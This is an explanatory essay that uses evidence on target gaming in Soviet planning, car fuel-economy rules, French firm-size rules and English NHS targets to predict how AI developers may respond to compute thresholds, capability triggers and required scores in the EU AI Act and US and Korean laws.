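# What target gaming in planned economies predicts for numerical thresholds in AI regulation

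## Plan targets and AI thresholds

The Soviet Union ran most of its economy by plan from the end of the 1920s until it broke up in 1991. Officials in Moscow set output targets for factories, farms and building sites, and judged managers against those targets. Managers responded by hiding how much they could produce, reporting goods that did not exist, and making goods that met the target but few other requirements.

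Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on numbers too. A company may take on legal duties if it trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, or if a test shows that the model can do something dangerous. Some laws also require companies to calculate and report a score. Planned economies are one of the few places to look for predictions about how people will respond, because they left some sixty years of evidence on what people do when their treatment by the authorities depends on a number, compared with about three years for AI law.

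### How a plan reached the factory

Mark Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) describes the chain of command. The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, chose the overall priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for each ministry and region, and the ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among the factories, farms and offices below them. Each factory director received a plan target, a quantity that the enterprise had to produce in a given period. The target had the force of law, and the director was solely responsible for meeting it.

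Targets for industry, construction and transport were usually in rubles, at fixed plan prices, so planners could add up goods as different as tractors and boots. Quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume. In both cases the authorities looked at actual output divided by planned output, and most officials' and managers' pay and reputation depended on that ratio.

Directors earned a bonus only if they met 100 per cent of the plan target. Harrison, citing the economist Joseph Berliner (1957), reports that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. Suppose a plant had a target of 1,000 tonnes a month and its director had a basic monthly salary of 1,000 rubles. The director would typically get a bonus of 200 to 500 rubles for producing 1,000 tonnes, but nothing extra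 for producing 980 or 990.

Besides money, a director who met the plan earned the loyalty of the rest of the management team, who shared in the gains. A director who missed it attracted unwelcome attention, and repeated failure could bring a reprimand, a transfer or lasting damage to a career. The officials above the director were under pressure too, because they won promotion by reporting that the plans below them had gone smoothly. In Harrison's account, most of a manager's various aims came down to fulfilling the plan, and the rule book was so complicated that even honest managers had to know which rules to break.

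### What the AI numbers measure

A threshold is a number in a rule at which legal duties begin or end. The most common thresholds in AI law are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers.

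Engineers commonly estimate the total FLOP by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^23 FLOP, and a model with a hundred billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 10^25.

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to measure danger directly, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, settled for training compute to define which models the law covers. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission did not think it feasible to list precisely what such a model must be able to do. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single figure that companies can estimate fairly easily,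 though the Commission accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Planners who added up output in rubles similarly accepted an imperfect measure in order to have a single figure.

Two other kinds of number are more closely related to what regulators care about. A capability trigger is a rule or company commitment that requires stricter safeguards when a test shows a dangerous ability. A mandated evaluation metric is a score or test that a law requires a developer or user of AI to compute, report or pass.

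### The European Union's compute line

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. The chapter's heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under the official text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact. Legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change the 10^25 figure.

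A provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) should estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method behind it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep counting, because any later training it does on the model adds to the same total.

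When it notifies the Commission, a provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, the provider should submit evidence of what the model can do, including actual or forecast results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A provider that wants its model to leave the systemic-risk class therefore has a reason to welcome low scores. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. If it accepts the provider's case, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify again when the relevant facts change substantially.

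A company that stops just short of 10^25 escapes the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model into the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Providers in the systemic-risk class must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

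The Commission's guidelines add two lower thresholds. A model will normally count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, records that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the law should not cover the smaller models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research. Models above 10^23 carry lighter duties, chiefly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can.

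The other threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Often the company will not know that figure and cannot estimate it, in which case the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. If the original used well over 10^25 FLOP, the substitute is lower than a third of the true figure, so the modifying company faces a stricter threshold because the original developer kept its compute secret. The European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

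Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds as technology changes. Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months.

### Thresholds outside the European Union

In the United States, the threshold is usually 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models above that level to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as revoked. The threshold remains in law because two states put it into their own statutes.

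California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that this count includes later fine-tuning. Most of the demanding duties apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill's supporters narrowed it to meet objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. This makes California's compute threshold more rigid than Europe's, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law whatever it can do.

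New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law. They replaced a compute-based test for "large" developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both state laws could also face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome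 national standard".

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government's decree under it also uses 10^26 operations as the starting point for safety duties.

| Rule | Number | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notification, evaluation, incident reports, security | In force; Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
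| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, text-to-image or text-to-video output | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Non-binding reading of duties in force |
| Commission guidelines on modified models | More than one third of the original's training compute | The modifier becomes a provider | Non-binding reading of duties in force |
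| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reporting; published risk framework for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety protocols for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's decree | 10^26 operations | Safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
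| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |

### Capability triggers and required scores

None of the rules in the table sets a test result at which a developer must tighten its safeguards. The closest thing in European law is "high impact capabilities", which the Commission is supposed to assess with technical tools that include indicators and benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not read that as a fixed level, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

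California lets large AI developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Each must publish a framework that covers how it defines and assesses those thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The statute itself defines catastrophic risk, which the National Law Review summarises as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the company decides which test result indicates that such a risk is near, and it usually runs the test itself.

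The EU already requires evaluations of AI models but sets no pass mark. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain and publish an audit that compares selection rates between groups of applicants.

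Europe's rules for "high-risk" AI systems would add more such measures, but legislators have postponed the rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists missing technical standards as one reason. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards and were still working on the rest.

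### Three kinds of gaming

Gaming means changing the measured number without serving the purpose for which somebody measures it, whether or not the law allows it. Students of planned economies have described three main kinds:

- **The ratchet effect:** a producer holds back performance because good results today raise the demands made tomorrow.
- **Output falsification:** a producer reports output that does not exist or is not finished. Soviet managers called this *pripiski*, or "add-ons".
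- **Quality-for-quantity substitution:** a producer meets the measured quantity by cutting something valued that nobody measures.

Soviet directors gamed targets they wanted to reach, whereas an AI developer near the 10^25 FLOP threshold would rather stay below it. The same is true of a company whose model might set off a capability trigger. If such a company misreports, it would probably leave things out, while Soviet directors added them. Required scores are more like plan targets, since a company usually wants them to look good. The question is which kinds of gaming will appear at which of these numbers, and how anyone outside the company could tell.

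For a long time, outsiders knew little about the Soviet case because researchers relied on a censored press and interviews with emigrants, who, as Harrison notes, often knew of events only secondhand. Court and party records that allow some counting became available from the archives much later.

One sign of gaming at a threshold is bunching, an unusual concentration of reported values just on the favourable side of the line. AI regulators would not see bunching just below 10^25 in the notifications they receive, because providers send the Commission a compute estimate only when a model has reached that threshold or is going to. To detect it, the AI Office would have to request the technical documentation, including details of computational resources, that providers of smaller general-purpose models keep. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class are mostly exempt from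 keeping this documentation.

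## How far a plan target resembles a regulatory threshold

AI companies are unlike Soviet factories in most respects, and the argument from planning to AI regulation does not need them to be alike. It needs five narrower claims to be true of both:

1. The regulated party knows more than the overseer about what it can do.
2. Something that the regulated party values depends on a number.
3. The number captures only part of what the overseer cares about.
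4. The overseer may change the terms after seeing the results.
5. The overseer may never find out about the gaming.

If all five conditions hold, gaming can be worthwhile, and the overseer will have trouble telling a good result from a gamed one. The argument weakens if any condition fails. For instance, an overseer who could see everything would hardly need the number, and nobody bothers to game a number that has no consequences for them. Soviet enterprises met all five conditions, while AI developers meet some better than others.

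### What developers know and what they stand to lose

Regulators know little about models that a company has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a product on the market leaves traces, such as user complaints, outside research and press coverage, while a model that only the company's staff use leaves none. California's law requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them, and gives the state no independent way to check. The American nuclear regulator, by comparison, has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

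Companies have also become less open with the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the index adding new questions and companies. But training compute, which the European threshold is based on, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The European Commission probably knows least about models just below the threshold, whose developers do not have to notify it.

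Developers sometimes don't know what their models can do either, whereas a Soviet director usually had a fair idea of what the plant could produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes several developers that applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that further tests would show a dangerous ability. A less cautious company could do little testing and truthfully report that it had found none.

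The stakes are harder to compare. A director who missed the plan lost a large part of his pay, whereas an AI company that crosses a threshold takes on testing, security and reporting duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to less careful competitors. But several leading developers had already adopted common safety measures voluntarily, so crossing the threshold may add little expense for them and give them little reason to avoid it.

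### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of what goes wrong with partial measures is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was criticising the use of money-supply figures to guide British monetary policy. His original point was that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down once somebody tries to use it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

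- **Regressional:** anyone who selects by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Some models exceed 10^25 FLOP because their developers used compute wastefully.
- **Extremal:** the measure and the goal go together in the range that people have observed, but not far outside it.
- **Causal:** the overseer's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher who raises test scores by changing the marks has not taught anybody anything.
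- **Adversarial:** somebody with different goals acts on the measure.

Gaming is the adversarial mechanism, and the others can make a threshold fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal rules that rely on proxies, reports that the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers questions, which does not count as training. A very capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is therefore weak evidence of gaming, since ordinary technical progress would also produce such models.

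### Changing the terms and checking the figures

Soviet planners tended to raise a target after a good year, whereas regulators of technology have moved their thresholds in both directions. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers improved, the government kept raising it, to 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, and the threshold had little to do with the security risks that had prompted it.

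The same government tightened a rule after a company designed products around it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there, but a year later the department restricted those too. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". Soviet directors feared a similar tightening, although Nvidia was able to sell its modified chips for a year first.

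The European Commission has to keep its threshold up to date, which might free some AI models from their duties, and it can also designate a model that stays below the threshold, so a developer near it could expect either kind of change. Updating the number may not do much about gaming, however. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn from experience and copy profitable rivals. When the legal line was vague, 36.7 per cent of firms ended up just inside it, compared with 41.1 per cent when it was clear and machine-readable. Letting the simulated regulator adjust the line and its audits in response to harm or clustering reduced the harm slightly but had no reliable effect on the clustering. The simulation contains no data from real firms, so it shows only that such behaviour follows from plausible assumptions.

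Soviet supervisors often tolerated false reports because good figures helped them too. The risk of discovery is different for AI companies, because the people who check them need not share their interest in the result. But few people do such checks so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little outside assessment of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

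### Floors and ceilings

A plan target is a floor that the regulated party wants to reach or exceed, so it has a reason to overstate its results, whereas compute thresholds and capability triggers are ceilings that it wants to stay under, so it has a reason to understate. Stories of factories that reported imaginary output are therefore a poor guide to such limits.

A better counterpart in planning is the information that factories gave planners. To set a target, planners had to know what each factory could produce, and they relied heavily on the factory's own reports. A director who admitted to spare capacity could expect a harder target, so directors had a reason to understate capacity before the target was set and to overstate output afterward.

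| AI number | Type | Counterpart under planning | Distortion to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Ceiling | Enquiry about a factory's capacity | Smaller training runs, or incomplete counts |
| Capability trigger | Ceiling | Enquiry about a factory's capacity | Weak tests, or results that understate the model |
| Required score | Floor | Output target | Inflated scores, or neglect of whatever the score leaves out |

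An AI developer also has incentives in both directions, because it wants customers to think highly of its models. This limits how far it can understate an ability that customers pay for. A company that advertises its model as an expert programmer will struggle to persuade a regulator that the same model is very poor at finding security flaws. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is easier to understate, since few customers ask for it and none would notice if the company played it down.

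Understatement is also harder to discover. If a factory reports tractors it never built, some farm will be short of tractors and may complain, but no reported tractors are missing when a factory hides that it could have built more. The same is true when a model could have done more harmful things in a test than it did.

### Competition, courts and rules that set no output

Carmakers seem to game thresholds even though, unlike Soviet directors, they have competitors and customers who can go elsewhere. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod 2010) studies the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon incurs a tax of $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 incurs $5,400. If carmakers ignored the steps, about as many models should fall just below a step as just above it. Between 1991 and 2009, 150 models had the lowest rating that qualified for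 a lower tax, and 99 fell a tenth of a mile per gallon short. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Sallee and Slemrod did not find the same pattern where no tax was at stake, either among light trucks, which are exempt, or among cars too efficient to pay the tax. Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side, which makes sense if adjusting a model has a fixed cost. Engineers probably made small adjustments of the kind they can make late in development, such as changing the lubricant or reprogramming the engine. These saved some fuel, so the rule had part of its intended effect.

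Japan's fuel-economy rules had a worse result. They set easier targets for heavier cars, and the target dropped at particular weights. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimate that manufacturers responded by making 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at roughly $1 billion a year. Competition did not prevent this, presumably because buyers did not bear most of the loss. Much of the harm that AI regulators worry about would likewise fall on people other than the developer's customers.

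Unlike a plan target, a threshold also does not tell a company how much to produce. Neither do the fuel-economy rules or French labour law, many of whose requirements begin when a firm has 50 employees. French firms cluster at 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that these requirements cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. The French case is closer to a compute threshold than the car rules are, because the French firms are staying below a threshold. People seem to respond to a threshold whenever enough changes there, whether or not anyone has ordered them to produce something.

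Courts make more of a difference, because they can punish a company that files a false report and protect companies against arbitrary changes in the rules. American agencies normally have to invite comments on a new rule and then wait 30 days before it takes effect, although the Commerce Department waived the wait when it restricted Nvidia's modified chips. Soviet directors had no comparable protection against a higher target. However, courts do little about lawful gaming, and may even confirm that it is lawful. A 1992 American law on home taping imposed royalties on digital recording devices but left computer hard drives out of a key definition. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player that copied files from a computer, the court ruled that the law did not cover the device, while acknowledging that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". An AI developer that trained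 a model just below a threshold would have an even simpler defence, since it would only need to show that the model was below the threshold.

### What it costs to stay below a compute threshold

Competition does give AI developers a reason not to shrink their models, because customers will pay more for better ones. The following example uses invented figures to show how strong that reason might be.

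Suppose a developer's profit from training a model is a·ln(C) − pC, where C is the training compute, p is the price of each operation, and a describes how quickly revenue grows with compute. The natural logarithm, ln, means that every doubling of compute adds the same amount of revenue. Profit is highest when one more operation would earn exactly what it costs, so a/C = p. The developer therefore prefers to use a/p operations, which cost a in total. If a is $100 million, each doubling of compute adds about $69 million in revenue.

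Suppose the developer's preferred amount of compute is k times the threshold. If the developer cuts its compute to the threshold, it loses a·ln(k) in revenue and saves a(1 − 1/k) in computing costs. The net loss is a(ln(k) − 1 + 1/k).

| Preferred compute | Revenue lost | Computing cost saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent above the threshold | $26 million | $23 million | $3 million |
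| Twice the threshold | $69 million | $50 million | $19 million |
| Ten times the threshold | $230 million | $90 million | $140 million |

A developer loses little by shrinking its model slightly to stay under the threshold, because the last operations in a training run earn barely more than they cost, but the loss grows quickly with larger cuts. If the duties above the threshold cost $10 million, a developer would gain by shrinking its model only if it had planned to use no more than about 1.6 times the threshold. If the duties cost $1 million, the limit would be about 1.16 times.

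So only developers near the threshold would shrink their models. Under the European rule, if the duties cost $10 million, there would be unusually few models between 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and unusually many just under 10^25. Detecting this pattern would require fairly precise estimates of training compute. Developers at ten times the threshold would accept the duties unless these cost more than $140 million or the developers could find another way to avoid the rule.

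Some of the example's assumptions could easily be wrong. It assumes that every developer has the same budget, but one that wants to train with ten times the threshold compute probably spends more and would lose more by cutting back. It also assumes that more training compute is the only way to improve a model. A developer that can recover some of the lost quality by using more compute when the model answers questions would lose less, so shrinking would be worthwhile over a wider range. In Europe, the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold would narrow that range, since a developer might shrink its model and end up with the duties anyway.

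### Targets in England's health service

England provides a test of whether these patterns can arise without a Soviet state. From 2001 the government published annual star ratings for National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. Each rating summarised a trust's performance on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this a regime of "targets and terror" and treat it as a watered-down version of the Soviet system.

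One target required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. If staff record response times honestly, the number of responses should decline gradually as the times get longer. Bevan and Hood show a case in which the number jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly implies that somebody had recorded times of between eight and nine minutes as eight minutes or less. An official inspectorate found evidence of such "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts. The 75 per cent target was a floor, but the eight-minute limit was a ceiling on each journey, and staff met the floor by understating the times.

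Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. In 2002–03, 139 of the 158 hospital trusts officially achieved this for 90 per cent of their patients, but only 69 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. Old recording systems or patients misremembering their waits may explain some of the gap, though it would be odd for such errors to be so one-sided. There is also direct evidence that some hospitals gamed the target. They left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, because the four hours began only when patients entered the building.

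The targets also harmed patients they did not cover. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and the parliamentary committee that reported the case thought the true number was probably higher.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed their figures. Nobody knows the rate for the whole NHS, because nobody systematically audited the data. Most of the evidence emerged through particular inquiries or by luck, even though England had a free press, independent courts and many inspectors. The NHS lacked the kind of competition that AI companies face, but the carmakers faced it and still responded to their thresholds.

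Waiting times nevertheless fell. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in hospital dropped from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the service. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and 10, 16 and 22 per cent of the people on their respective waiting lists had waited that long. In a later *British Medical Journal* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. The official figures probably exaggerate those improvements, but the figure from the patient survey, which hospitals could not edit, also rose by eight percentage points in two years.

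## The ratchet effect: why producers hid what they could do

Producers have a reason to hide what they can do when a planner bases next year's target on this year's output. Suppose a plant can produce 1,100 tonnes, and the planner orders 1,000 and pays a bonus for every tonne above that. A director who produces 1,100 tonnes will earn a larger bonus this year but face a harder target next year, so it may be wiser to stop at 1,010. A demanding target does not create this incentive by itself. If next year's target did not depend on this year's output, a director ordered to produce 1,200 tonnes might falsify the report, but would gain nothing by producing less.

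Economists call the planner's practice of raising targets after good results the ratchet principle, and the producer's response of holding back the ratchet effect. Planners can follow the principle without causing the effect, and much of the dispute about the Soviet evidence is about this difference.

Workers in market economies have behaved the same way. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes interviews with American piece workers that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published in 1931. In one department of a large tyre plant, workers had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and management immediately cut the rate. From then on, the workers assumed $7 a day was the most the company would pay and avoided exceeding it, although they could have produced much more.

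### How much of the incentive survives

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who weighs this year's bonus against next year's target. A simple version needs three numbers:

- **b** is the bonus for each unit above the target. The manager loses the same amount for each unit below it.
- **λ** is the share of any excess that the planner adds to the next target.
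- **ρ** is the manager's discount rate. If ρ is 0.1, the manager regards 1.10 rubles next year as worth 1 ruble today.

Suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year and leaves output in every later year unchanged.

1. This year the manager earns b more.
2. Next year's target is λ units higher, so the manager earns bλ less.
3. Next year's excess over the target is therefore λ units smaller, and the planner adds λ² less to the target after that. Two years from now the target is higher by λ − λ², or λ(1 − λ).
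4. The same thing happens every year, so the increase in the target fades by a factor of (1 − λ) each time.
5. The manager discounts a loss k years away by (1 + ρ)^k. The losses add up to b[λ/(1 + ρ) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + ρ)² + …], which is a geometric series with the sum bλ/(ρ + λ).
6. Subtracting this from b leaves b·ρ/(ρ + λ), the lasting reward for one more unit.

For example, suppose the bonus is 60 rubles a tonne, with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1. An extra tonne earns the manager 60 rubles now but costs 30 rubles next year, 15 the year after, 7.50 the year after that, and so on. After discounting, these losses total 50 rubles, so the extra tonne is worth only 10 rubles to the manager, a sixth of the bonus. The manager will still produce any tonne that takes less than 10 rubles' worth of effort, but not those that would take between 10 and 60.

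| Share of excess added to the next target (λ) | Incentive left if ρ = 0.1 | Incentive left if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 0.5 | 17 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 9 per cent | 33 per cent |

The effect is strongest for patient managers. A manager who did not discount the future at all would gain nothing from extra output, because the later losses would add up to exactly b. One who expects to move to another post soon has less reason to hold back, so rotating managers between jobs might help.

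### Why planners could not promise to stop

The planner could solve this problem by promising not to raise the target, if the factory believed the promise. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models the case where it would not. Unlike Weitzman's planner, who follows a known rule for revising targets, this planner sets the terms for one year, sees what the factory produces, and then sets whatever terms look best for the second year. The factory is either strong or weak, and only its director knows which.

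An invented example shows why a strong factory might hide its capacity. The planner pays 10 rubles for each tonne above a quota of 50 tonnes. A weak factory does best by producing 100 tonnes, which costs 500 rubles and lets it break even. A strong factory does best by producing 200 tonnes, which costs 1,000 rubles and earns 1,500. It could also imitate the weak factory by producing 100 tonnes, which would cost it only 250 rubles.

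If the planner sees 200 tonnes, it knows the factory is strong and raises the quota to 100 tonnes, which takes away the whole surplus. If the planner believes the factory is weak, it leaves the quota at 50 tonnes. The second year is the last, so the strong factory no longer has a reason to hide its strength and produces 200 tonnes under either quota.

| Strong factory's output in year 1 | Surplus in year 1 | Quota in year 2 | Surplus in year 2 | Total |
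|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 500 rubles | 100 tonnes | 0 | 500 rubles |
| 100 tonnes | 250 rubles | 50 tonnes | 500 rubles | 750 rubles |

Hiding costs the director 250 rubles this year and brings in 500 next year, so it pays if next year's rubles are worth more than half as much as this year's. Hiding is even more attractive for a factory only slightly better than the weak one. With the same kind of costs, a factory 20 per cent more productive than the weak one would give up only a sixth of what it stood to gain.

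However, the planner in this example is too trusting. A planner who knows that some strong factories are hiding will offer harsher terms to every factory that produces 100 tonnes, which reduces the gain from hiding. Freixas and colleagues prove that, for any given first-year bonus, only one outcome is possible. If strong factories lose little enough by hiding, they all hide, and if they lose enough, none do. In between, each strong factory hides with the probability that makes hiding and producing openly equally profitable.

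A planner who could make a credible promise would never do worse than one who could not, because they could always promise to do what they would have done anyway. In the example, a promise to keep the quota at 50 tonnes for both years would persuade the strong factory to produce 200 tonnes each year. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners did not make such promises. A planner could change the terms at any time, and a successor might not feel bound by them. Writing plans years ahead for many enterprises would have been very expensive. Planners also learned from sources other than output, and a full commitment would have had to specify how they would use any new information.

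Freezing the terms also prevents the planner from using what it learns. Freixas and colleagues cite a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that a planner who can make binding commitments does better with a rule for revising the terms than with fixed terms, despite the ratchet effect. So the damage comes from the producer's fear of how the planner will use the information, and the planner can reduce that damage by limiting the use in advance.

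A planner who cannot commit has other ways to get strong factories to reveal themselves, but they are costly. One is to pay a larger bonus in the first year, so that a strong factory usually loses more money by hiding. Another is to set terms so harsh that weak factories shut down. A strong factory could then hide only by producing nothing, which costs it more. Freixas and colleagues show that shutting down weak factories can be the planner's best policy even when a planner setting terms for only one year would keep them running.

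The ratchet effect doesn't depend on state ownership. Freixas and colleagues point to regulators that cut the price a company may charge once it proves efficient, and to carmakers facing emission limits. If a carmaker shows it can build a cleaner engine cheaply, the regulator may tighten the limit. Tirole and Laffont (1988) analysed a similar two-period relationship in which the overseer observes cost or profit and the other party is free to quit once it sees the new terms. AI developers have some of that freedom because they can decline to offer a model in a particular market.

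### Hidden reserves and cautious success

Soviet directors certainly hid resources. According to Harrison, they kept excess stocks of equipment and materials, and sometimes extra land and workers. The stocks were unauthorised, and planners who learned of them would have ordered the enterprise to use them. Party investigators found a textile factory near Vladimir that had met its 1952 plan with unauthorised equipment, and a building-materials factory near Moscow that had hired too many workers. In 1958, an Uzbek cotton farm used undeclared fields to inflate its reported yield per hectare.

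Few such cases reached the investigators. In each one, the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider reported corruption, nepotism or some other abuse. Harrison suspects that the cases were rare in the files because hidden reserves generally worked. A director who met the plan from a private stockpile gave customers and superiors no reason to complain.

Directors would have wanted reserves of spare materials even without the ratchet effect, because planned deliveries often failed to arrive and the authorities could suddenly raise a target partway through the period. Reserves are therefore weaker evidence of the effect than they first appear. The ratchet did give directors a reason to keep quiet about their reserves and to leave some unused in a good year.

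Alec Nove, a British economist who specialised in the Soviet economy, described a wise director as one who fulfils 105 per cent of the plan but never 125. This is an observer's rule of thumb, so we can't infer from it how many directors could have reached 125 per cent.

Harrison's figures on false reports avoid that difficulty. A director who invented output was not limited by what the plant could make, and bonuses for exceeding the plan were generous. If only this year's bonus mattered, one would expect at least some claims well above the plan. In 16 cases where party files record the claimed result, the lowest claim was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent. Harrison takes this as evidence that managers wanted to keep planners' expectations down.

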